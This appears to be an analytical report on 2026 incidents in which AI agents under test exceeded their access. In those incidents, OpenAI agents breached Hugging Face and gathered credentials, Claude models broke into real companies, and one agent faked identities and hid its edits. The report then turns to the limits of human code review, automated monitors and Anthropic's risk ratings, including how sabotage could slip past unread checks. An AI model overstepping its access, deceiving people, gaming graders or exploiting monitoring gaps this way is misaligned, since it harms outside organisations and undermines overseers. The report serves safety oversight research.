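Some details are harder to explain as cheating. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some deliberately gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Researchers worry about schemers partly because they expect schemers to seek this general kind of access, whatever their final aim.

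The investigators could not determine the agents' motives. They had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants were lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if they were. OpenAI's terms for the investigation also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, this is one of the questions METR thinks an incident investigation should ask.

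### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, starting in April.

The models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran it, had misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no connection. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual filters and monitoring against misuse were off, although the models had been through safety training.

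The three models behaved differently when they met the real world:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to go further into the company's systems.
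- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic said it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is largely convincing, because the models were instructed to break into a system and had been told that everything around them was simulated. Anthropic also described no attempt by the models to hide their work from the company.

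But the false instructions only partly explain what happened. In two of its runs, Opus 4.7 decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It never reconsidered, even when strangers' systems began installing the package. An agent that talks itself out of its own objections can do serious damage without any hidden aim.

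Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is rare, but an AI company runs many tests. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had detected the intrusion, so without the review the breaches might never have been discovered.

### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual traffic coming from a test of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run the test 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

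AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters. No agent escaped from its test environment. Even an accurate list of the agents' permissions would have given no warning of what they did, because AISI had not foreseen that they would use the internet to target real people.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left instructions and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them. AISI stopped every run within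 an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

This is the clearest of the three cases of concealment from people, but the agent was deceiving outsiders. AISI did not report that the agent had also misled AISI about what it was doing, as a scheming system would. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the agent trying to complete its task. It could not tell how far the agent understood that the people were real.

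Faulty instructions in some runs made it seem to agents that they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. OpenAI's impossible tasks seem to have had a similar effect. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so better-designed tests would probably reduce this behaviour but not eliminate it.

In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

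### What kept the harm small

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended access | No internet and no contact between agents | No internet | Internet, for downloading tools |
| How agents went further | They exploited flaws in a shared service | They used a connection that testers had left open | They turned an open connection on outsiders |
| Safeguards off or missing | Misuse filters and monitoring of reasoning | Misuse filters and monitoring | Misuse filters |
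| Concealment | Mostly from automated checks | None described towards Anthropic | From members of the public |
| What ended the activity | Most runs stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest | One model stopped itself, and the registry removed the package | A maintainer refused the code, and staff stopped the runs |

Unusual conditions may explain the incidents. All three organisations had asked the models to break into something and had removed protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its models can be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. Nobody reported catastrophic damage, and OpenAI's reassurance of September 2025 was about deployed models,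 not models under test.

This is only partly reassuring. OpenAI's agents had begun misusing its infrastructure during training, before the July tests, and training is a routine part of an AI company's work. The hundredfold reduction is in propensity, so a hundred times as many runs would cancel it out. Weak containment during testing also exposes outsiders to models whose behaviour the developer does not yet understand.

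The harm at Hugging Face was small partly because of the agents' aims. One agent held a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's working machines, and its reasoning cited the ethical risk of using it that way. Another, which had organised much of the effort to fool the scorer and gave some orders during the attack, appeared to lose interest once a search turned up nothing useful for its test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Limited opportunity is supposed to offer protection whatever a model's aims are, but these agents had plenty of opportunity to do more damage.

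The incidents matter to the argument even if none of them involved scheming, because a schemer with the same skills and access could have reached the same machines and then deleted them or hidden there. It might also have been harder to notice than the 700 agents, which posted on a shared board. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also called it a warning shot.

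The evidence cannot show how often agents exceed their access in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but customers rarely have a team that reads transcripts afterwards, so such activity could be missed. Two of the companies that Claude broke into had not noticed the break-ins and learned of them from an AI developer.

### Pauses, a withheld model and safety cases

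OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack and slowed its work on others. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, it said it was tightening its safeguards because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

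OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Automated monitors that read models' reasoning had covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI replayed the attack with its new safeguards in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the safeguards alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied this attack when it improved its monitors, so the replay is weak evidence about how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

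A live case in September is better evidence. During training, an OpenAI model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI's containment had also failed two months earlier, in the attack on Hugging Face, but the company took longer to find out then.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

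Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would train models not to exploit flaws in their tests, strengthen the barriers around the models and use partly trained models to look for gaps. They would also keep records that agents cannot alter and run live monitoring that can pause training automatically. Each measure addresses something that went wrong in July. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models by a company or its customers, where agents have the wide permissions that make unauthorized access most dangerous.

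OpenAI later relied less on any single barrier. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing, and reported that OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack their boundaries. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, said the Hugging Face attack had shown why "we should not rely on sandboxing alone", meaning the use of isolated environments that limit what a program can affect. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

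According to the November post, OpenAI depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. As the model gains broader access, alignment and system-wide controls matter more. OpenAI therefore relies less on limited access once people are using the model for real work, although in September 2025 it had offered limited opportunity as a reassurance about deployed models.

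The other two organisations, Anthropic and AISI, also tightened access and monitoring. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of the breaches and promised continuous monitoring of test records and closer checks on outside suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company temporarily halted training and reorganised. AISI now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access and is building monitors that can block an action while a test is running. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

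## Human review

During UK AISI's tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a maintainer refused it. The argument from limited opportunity assumes that people normally review an AI system's work this way before it takes effect, and so would catch a harmful act in time.

When a chatbot suggested code and a programmer decided whether to copy it into a file, a person had a chance to review the code before it took effect. An agent takes actions itself as it works, and a person may review them beforehand, at the end, days later or never.

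### Approving, checking and sampling

People use "review" for three practices. One is approval, as when a coding agent asks its user before it runs a command. A refusal can prevent even irreversible harm, such as the deletion of a database. But the user sees one command at a time, and a harmful plan can consist of commands that each look ordinary.

Another form of human review is checking finished work. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reads before merging it into the main version. The colleague can keep a hidden fault out of the product, but can do nothing about what the agent did while working. For example, an agent may copy a confidential file and still submit flawless code.

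After agents act, a person or a monitoring program reads a sample of their logs. This review cannot prevent the acts it uncovers, but it can reveal a pattern across many sessions and stop a plan that needs more time.

| | What it can stop | What it misses or finds too late |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One damaging command, before it runs | Harm spread over commands that look ordinary |
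| Checking finished work | A fault in the work, before others rely on it | Anything the agent did while producing the work |
| Sampling records | The later stages of a long plan | Quick harm, and whatever falls outside the sample |

Approval before an action is the only form of human review that protects against an act that does its damage at once, but it seems to be the weakest form in practice. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Code usually showed users any command that was not on their list of allowed ones. The users' checks appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the request. Anthropic thought users had probably stopped being careful because almost every command they checked was harmless. Most users also let the software approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

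Anthropic was stricter about finished work, requiring a person to review code before it entered the company's shared codebases. This rule covered the large majority of the important code used directly to develop models or run infrastructure, but only some research code. People use results from research code to judge whether a model is safe, so a model trying to slant those results would often be working on code the rule did not cover.

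### How much there is to read

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

These are Anthropic's own counts. They roughly match the range of 70% to 90% that a company spokesperson gave in January, according to Fortune (2026). Other software companies had reported much lower shares. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025.

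Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its AI research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. For reviewers, though, the number of lines matters more than their value, because they have to read a line to find out whether it is useful. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much with the same care.

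The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring because it means code still has to pass human review, but it also gives the company a strong reason to look for ways around that review.

Some AI researchers say they have mostly stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another had produced, and that people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier. Two remarks cannot show how common this is, but both researchers work at a company whose reassurance depended partly on human review.

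### Twice the output at one company

The most detailed figures come from outside the AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

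Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
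|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one other person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Applying these shares to the average developer's output gives rough monthly counts. Pull requests that received a written comment from a colleague rose from about eight to about nine, while those that no colleague reviewed rose from about two to about 14. Reviewers did roughly as much careful work as before, and most of the extra code was either approved without comment or reviewed only by a program.

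This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so many other companies have probably not gone as far. AI companies are at least as enthusiastic, and faults in their code matter more.

### Why steady quality figures settle little

Over the same period, the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat or fell slightly, and the merge rate slipped only a little. This is some evidence, but not proof, that the AI's work was sound and that people were right to read less of it.

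A steady revert rate may mean that the changes are as sound as before, but less careful review could produce a similar rate. Suppose that 1,000 changes contain 20 faults, and people notice and revert all of them. A year later, 1,000 changes contain 40 faults, but people read less closely and notice only half. The revert rate is 2% both times. The merge rate is even less informative, because a reviewer who approves without reading will merge nearly everything.

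He and colleagues looked for other signs of lower quality. They found no spike in bug fixes in the week or two after AI-written changes. Those changes drew about 9% more human comments than the same developers' other changes, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to merge once review began, so some reviewers were evidently taking care. The researchers count all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not claim that quality held up, because their measures would miss many defects and any code that is merely hard to maintain.

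Sabotage would be even harder to detect from such figures, because people revert a change when it breaks something, and a well-made backdoor (a hidden way into a system) breaks nothing until somebody uses it.

Studies of open-source software disagree about how much review AI-written changes get. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests written by a person with an AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, and that projects were becoming less likely to merge agents' work without review. That study calculated a rate for each project before combining them, so that the largest projects would not dominate, which may explain part of the disagreement. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull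 requests were merged faster than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments.

Bodkin and colleagues studied review comments in more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and other large organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests in which the researchers detected no use of AI, as they had in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers were leaving fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines on those changes, and only 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes that used AI. The review rate alone would not have shown this drop. The drop only suggests that people reviewed less carefully, because a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong also writes nothing.

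Projects that skip some reviews appear to choose which ones by risk. *3100 Opinions* found that, among projects that merged anything without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This is a sensible use of scarce time for catching honest mistakes, but a scheming system could work out which changes nobody reads and quietly weaken a test so that it lets a later fault through.

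### What approval amounts to

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and AI at least collaborates on more than 90%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".

A person still signs off on even the work that Claude leads, but Bodkin and colleagues object that someone can do so without understanding it. A researcher might approve a result after rerunning a key experiment, or after only reading a one-page summary that Claude wrote and replying "looks good". Anthropic had cited frequent human participation as a reason, though only a weak one, to expect little harm from sandbagging in its safety research. That reason is much weaker if the participation consists of reading summaries.

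Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on it until somebody could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing leading AI developers that requires this. Such audits would probably discourage careless approval, but a team can understand its own design and still miss one altered line.

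### Automated monitors

AI companies use AI to check some of the work that people don't review. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company was using a monitoring program based on the older Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. For over 90% of employees, the program checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced.

Each check also covered the agent's earlier actions in the session, so coverage was higher than 10%. If the program had picked actions at random and the agent had taken 20 more actions after a harmful one, the chance that at least one check included the harmful action would have been about 89% (1 − 0.9^21). If the harmful action had been the agent's last, the chance would have been 10%.

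The program flagged around 10,000 items a week, far more than anyone could read. A second model discarded common false alarms, and a third summarised the rest. One AI control researcher, a specialist in keeping untrusted models in check, then read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week. Most of what the researcher knew about the agents' behaviour had therefore passed through several stages of filtering and summarising by Claude.

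In Anthropic's tests, the first layer caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, nearly all of 83 attacks supplied by outside researchers, and all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include something harmful. But older, weaker models had helped to produce some of these attacks, and staff had not reworked the five transcripts to get past the monitor. Anthropic also had not tested the system as a whole or the second model, which filters out false alarms and could mistakenly discard alerts about real attacks.

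Neither the monitor nor employees found anything in real use that would have contributed significantly to the dangers Anthropic was assessing. The monitor did not cover every internal use of the model, and the checks on autonomous agents were still changing quickly. Only some of those agents ran in sandboxes, and Anthropic had not designed or tested the monitors for them to detect sabotage.

It did not monitor for sabotage by the model when outside customers used it, apart from ordinary channels through which users and researchers could report a problem. Whether anyone checked the model's work depended on the customer. OpenAI's reassurance in 2025 was about deployed models, and if its customers resemble the company that He and colleagues studied, much of those models' work is now accepted without anyone reading it closely.

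A model also reviewed pull requests at Anthropic. In February, its review supplemented the compulsory human review and could not block a change. In June, Anthropic wrote that the automated reviewer read every proposed change. The company estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated reviewer could catch some mistakes that people did not. It would presumably have missed the other two-thirds, even though they were accidents that nobody had tried to hide.

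At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review replaced some human review. Late in the study, the company began letting some changes through on automatic approval. Anthropic had kept its human reviewers as of February, but it faces the same pressure with eight times the code.

By April, Anthropic said that its monitoring had improved since Opus 4.6. But while developing Claude Mythos Preview, it had found errors in its monitoring, training, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors made Mythos Preview significantly more dangerous, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

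OpenAI also relies heavily on automated monitors. It has extended them since the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in tests the monitors did not cover. The agents had written their plans in plain language, which is what such monitors read, so the attack probably shows a gap in coverage more than a failure of monitoring.

### From a claim about people to a claim about models

The claim that a person reads every change before it is merged describes how a model is deployed. An auditor could check it against the company's records, and it can stay true when a better model arrives. The claim that a monitor would catch a harmful change depends on how well the model can hide what it is doing. A company that replaces human readers with monitors may still describe its work as "reviewed", although the reassurance now depends partly on how capable the model is.

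Human reviewers and monitors differ in degree, since both can stop only what they recognise. But monitors don't get bored after 10,000 harmless commands, and a company can afford to have them read everything.

But the same monitor may become less accurate as the agents it watches improve. METR gave AI agents a second, unrelated task to do alongside their ordinary work, and had another model read their actions and flag the agents that were doing something extra. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was compared with the agent.

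A company's strongest model is usually the one it needs to watch, so it often has no stronger model to use as a monitor. Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical safety case describes the resulting choice between a weaker monitor that misses more and a copy of the agent that might cooperate with the original. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to watch Opus 4.6, accepting a somewhat weaker monitor. It also avoided training the new model directly to look good to its monitors, which could teach a model to hide its misbehaviour from them.

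The monitor therefore needs a new test for each new model, and the test is less informative if its simulated attackers are weak.

### Catching a few attempts

Anthropic has a good reply to much of this. Its monitoring does not need to catch everything, because a few clear detections could lead it to withdraw or restrict the model. For targeted sabotage of safety research, it thought that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the rest. It could also undo most of the damage if it found out reasonably quickly.

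Human review works best against a plan that needs many steps, because each step is another chance to catch the model. But a long plan may offer fewer chances than its number of steps suggests. If a model uses the same trick 30 times and the reviewer does not recognise it, all 30 uses may go undetected. A varied plan is therefore riskier for a schemer than a repetitive one.

Catching an attempt helps only if people recognise it as scheming and act. Opus 4.6 very occasionally tried to force a change into the main version of some code, or used login details in ways the user had not intended. Anthropic said it was less likely to investigate failures that were rare and had no clear path to catastrophe, and a careful schemer would want its failures to look like that. The company had not assessed how well its investigations caught misaligned models. It expected them to expose blatant misbehaviour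 but not reliably anything subtler.

Developers have responded quickly to blatant cases, such as the signs that Claude had broken into real companies. OpenAI responded much more slowly to ambiguous signs, such as the messages its agents left one another in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

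## How Anthropic's risk reports rated limited opportunity, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI made its 2025 reassurance about limited opportunity in one post, with no rating to compare with later ones. Anthropic rated largely the same paths to harm in three successive reports and revised its overall rating in a fourth. These reports show that Anthropic mostly gave less weight to limited opportunity as its models became more capable and more widely used.

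### How Anthropic assesses a path

Each path in Anthropic's risk reports is an intermediate event that would make a later catastrophe more likely, such as a model copying itself to an outside server or planting a weakness in the company's code for a future model to exploit. The pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) described nine paths, of which seven were inside the company, one was at other AI developers and one was in governments. The report covered evidence up to 20 August 2025, mostly about Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues called it practice for duties that the company might later have under its own safety policy.

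For each path, Anthropic first rated how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity). It rated holding back safety research through deliberately bad work as high in frequency and low in complexity, because each piece of bad work would be easy but the model would need a great many of them. It gave the opposite ratings to copying a model to an outside server, which takes only a few acts, but difficult ones.

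Whether a path to harm needs difficult acts or constant misbehaviour affects which evidence is reassuring. If it needs difficult acts, an unreliable model will probably make mistakes that expose it. If it needs constant misbehaviour, the model would need a persistent harmful goal, which testing and everyday use would probably have revealed. A path that needs neither requires its own barriers.

Anthropic judged leaks the path to catastrophe it was least able to rule out, although it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other paths would. An agent that could read confidential documents might post them on the internet, and a handful of such posts could do serious damage. Most technical employees had broad enough access to collect a lot of sensitive information, and agents could have similar access. Anthropic restricted access to customer data much more tightly.

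Anthropic then listed the mitigating factors for each path and rated each one weak, moderate or strong. Monitoring and lack of propensity appear on every path. Limited opportunity has no heading of its own, but several factors depend on it, including "limited dependence on AI" and "restricted affordances".

The ratings are judgements in words. Anthropic wrote in the pilot that it did not understand the paths well enough to agree on a precise probability, so a fall from moderate to weak shows the direction of the change but not its size.

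### From the pilot to Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic applied the same method to Claude Opus 4.6, this time with eight paths. In the table, an arrow marks a rating that changed between the two reports. The last column includes any other factor that Anthropic rated moderate or strong in either report.

| Path to harm | Frequency, complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring | Other factors |
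|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | High, low | Strong | Weak | Limited dependence on AI: moderate → weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Hidden weaknesses in the company's code | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security defences: moderate |
| Poisoned training data for future models | Moderate, moderate | Strong | Moderate | None |
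| Leaks of company secrets | Low, low | Moderate | Weak | None (path absent in February) |
| Copying itself out and running independently | Low, high | Moderate | Strong → moderate | Limited stakes: moderate. Security on the model weights: moderate → weak. Limited skill: moderate → weak |
| Rogue deployment inside the company | Moderate, high | Moderate | Weak | Limited skill: moderate → not listed |
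| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Limited deployments: moderate → weak |
| Slanted advice to governments | High, moderate | Strong | Moderate → weak | Restricted affordances: strong → moderate |

Every rating that changed went down. Four of the eight downgrades concern limits on opportunity, two concern the model's skill and two concern monitoring. The ratings for lack of propensity did not change.

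In both reports, Anthropic wrote that Claude did not commonly do any critical part of the company's safety research without frequent human participation and review. But it cut its rating of this protection from moderate in the pilot to weak in February. In the pilot, it thought deliberately poor work was unlikely to more than triple the time needed to implement a particular experiment or safeguard. In February, it changed triple to quadruple. Anthropic expected the protection to weaken further as it built agents to automate safety research.

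In the pilot, Anthropic did not expect other AI developers to use Claude regularly for sensitive internal work with broad affordances. It expected them mostly to test the model or use it casually. By February it believed that major technology companies, including some other frontier AI developers, would use Opus 4.6 substantially. Anthropic thought its terms of service would probably still prevent large, long-running use of Claude to build competing models, but it rated this protection weak. The factor therefore disappeared from the summary table, which included additional factors like this one only if they were moderate or strong.

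For governments, Anthropic lowered its rating of restricted affordances from strong to moderate but kept them in the summary. It argued that governments are slow to adopt new technology and that AI models do not have a reputation for being highly reliable. Anthropic has no safeguard that enforces this limit. The company is predicting how cautious officials will be, and it has limited means of checking that prediction. In the pilot, Anthropic acknowledged that customers who connect their own software to Claude can give it any powerful affordances they like and will not always tell the company what those affordances can do. More reliable models could also remove this protection by giving officials a reason to be less cautious.

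The security of the model weights also depends on the agent's skill. In the pilot, Anthropic wrote that limits on outgoing data and a two-person approval rule gave fairly strong protection against agents with less than expert ability or little knowledge of its systems. An agent with expert ability and good knowledge of those systems has more opportunity to steal the weights under the same controls.

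### The April 2026 statement about Mythos Preview

Anthropic addressed limited opportunity most plainly in its 7 April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff were using the model widely for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without frequent human contact. It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not always reliably. Anthropic wrote that the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions on the company's list of pathways, and that the company "cannot rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways".

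The word "solely" implies that restrictions still had some value. For the most autonomous internal uses, Anthropic either confined the model to a sandbox or used a program that could block its actions. But Anthropic had tested neither measure against the paths, and it thought the model could probably bypass at least one of them, because the model had already bypassed earlier versions while doing harmless work. Anthropic expected these measures to reduce the chance of success only slightly.

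Anthropic also dropped an earlier argument from opportunity. In February, it had argued that a single Opus 4.6 session was very unlikely to have what it needed to cause a catastrophe. The corresponding passage in April starts instead with the ways the model might try to spread a harmful aim to other sessions and the chance that somebody would notice. Anthropic also limited this argument to attacks that take days and to damage it could undo.

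The April report covered six paths, all inside the company, and assessed separately whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic had rated three of the factors on these paths strong in the pilot and two in February, but it rated none strong in April. The downgrades now included propensity. On the path of a rogue deployment inside the company, Anthropic cut lack of propensity from moderate to weak, because the model might launch one just to get around a permission or a usage limit while finishing a task. This fits METR's conclusion about the four AI companies it studied in the same period.

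One factor moved the other way when Anthropic replaced "limited dependence on AI" with "limited trust in overall reliability", which it rated moderate on the path of deliberately poor work. The argument now depended on staff not trusting the model's work without human review, validation of important results and automated searches for bugs, rather than on people taking part in most of the research. These checks were meant to catch innocent mistakes, but they would also catch some deliberate ones. Anthropic thought deliberately poor work was unlikely to reverse the conclusions of a project that was at least one employee's main priority, or to more than quadruple the time an experiment took. It gave no such estimate for projects that are nobody's main priority, where an agent's work probably gets the least scrutiny.

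The higher rating therefore rests partly on a new argument, which has the same weakness as the old one. Anthropic expected it to become less convincing as models became more reliable, because staff would then have less reason to check.

Anthropic still relied on limited opportunity outside the company. It set aside every path based on external use because few customers had Mythos Preview, and it made a similar argument about agents passing plans to one another on the open internet, where it would have less chance to monitor them. Anthropic left the paths through other developers and governments out of the assessment because of its decision to limit release, without any new evidence about how those organisations would use such a model.

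Wide internal access weakened the argument from opportunity, but it also gave Anthropic better evidence about propensity. Anthropic examined records of real use during an internal pilot, which probably included opportunities relevant to all six paths, and found no sign of a hidden aim.

That evidence was mixed. When Mythos Preview met a technical obstacle, it occasionally ignored instructions and ordinary norms to get past it. It was usually open about this, but Anthropic's monitoring found that in fewer than one in 500,000 outputs, the model was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. Anthropic saw no connection between this behavior and a hidden aim. But it thought an extreme case could accidentally amount to one of the paths, for instance if the model worked around a security rule and left a permanent vulnerability.

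Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it called the model the best-aligned it had released. It attributed the higher risk to the model's greater capability, and concluded that safeguards would have to improve faster to keep the risk low.

### The August 2026 rating

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August 2026. It covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its assessment of misalignment focused mainly on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release it.

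Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including the test breaches it had disclosed in July. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

The breaches also raised doubts about the earlier ratings. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside organisation's systems. The company's first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic therefore did not know about the incident when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 in February. The incident happened during a misconfigured hacking test and does not show that the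 model had a hidden aim. But Anthropic's February argument relied partly on the absence of warning signs, and the company had not seen everything its models had done.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further case of similar or greater severity. This is considerably stronger evidence than the first search provided, although the second stage depends on Claude's judgement.

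Some caveats in the August report concern whether the company's tests and monitors can be trusted. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand how people oversee them better, than researchers believe. If so, Anthropic would have less reason to be confident that a model could not exploit gaps in monitoring. The company also described a model that deliberately underperforms on a test to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Such a model would create its own opportunity, because the misleading result would lead the developer to use it more widely or check it less.

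A safeguard can also be missing for months before anyone notices. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and raised its rating for that risk too. The gap concerned misuse by people, not scheming, but a company that relies on automated checks against scheming also needs to know that the checks are running.

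The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report has a section on unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Even a few such agents matter to the argument from limited opportunity, because the main protection left is that they don't attempt harm, or that they lack the skill to do it.

### What METR thought of the reports

METR has reviewed several of these reports and agreed each time that the risk was low. Its disagreements were about the reasoning.

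METR objected to the pilot because Anthropic had not explained how complex sabotage would need to be. That affects the "complexity" ratings: if sabotaging safety research is easier than Anthropic assumed, a model's lack of skill gives less protection than those ratings imply.

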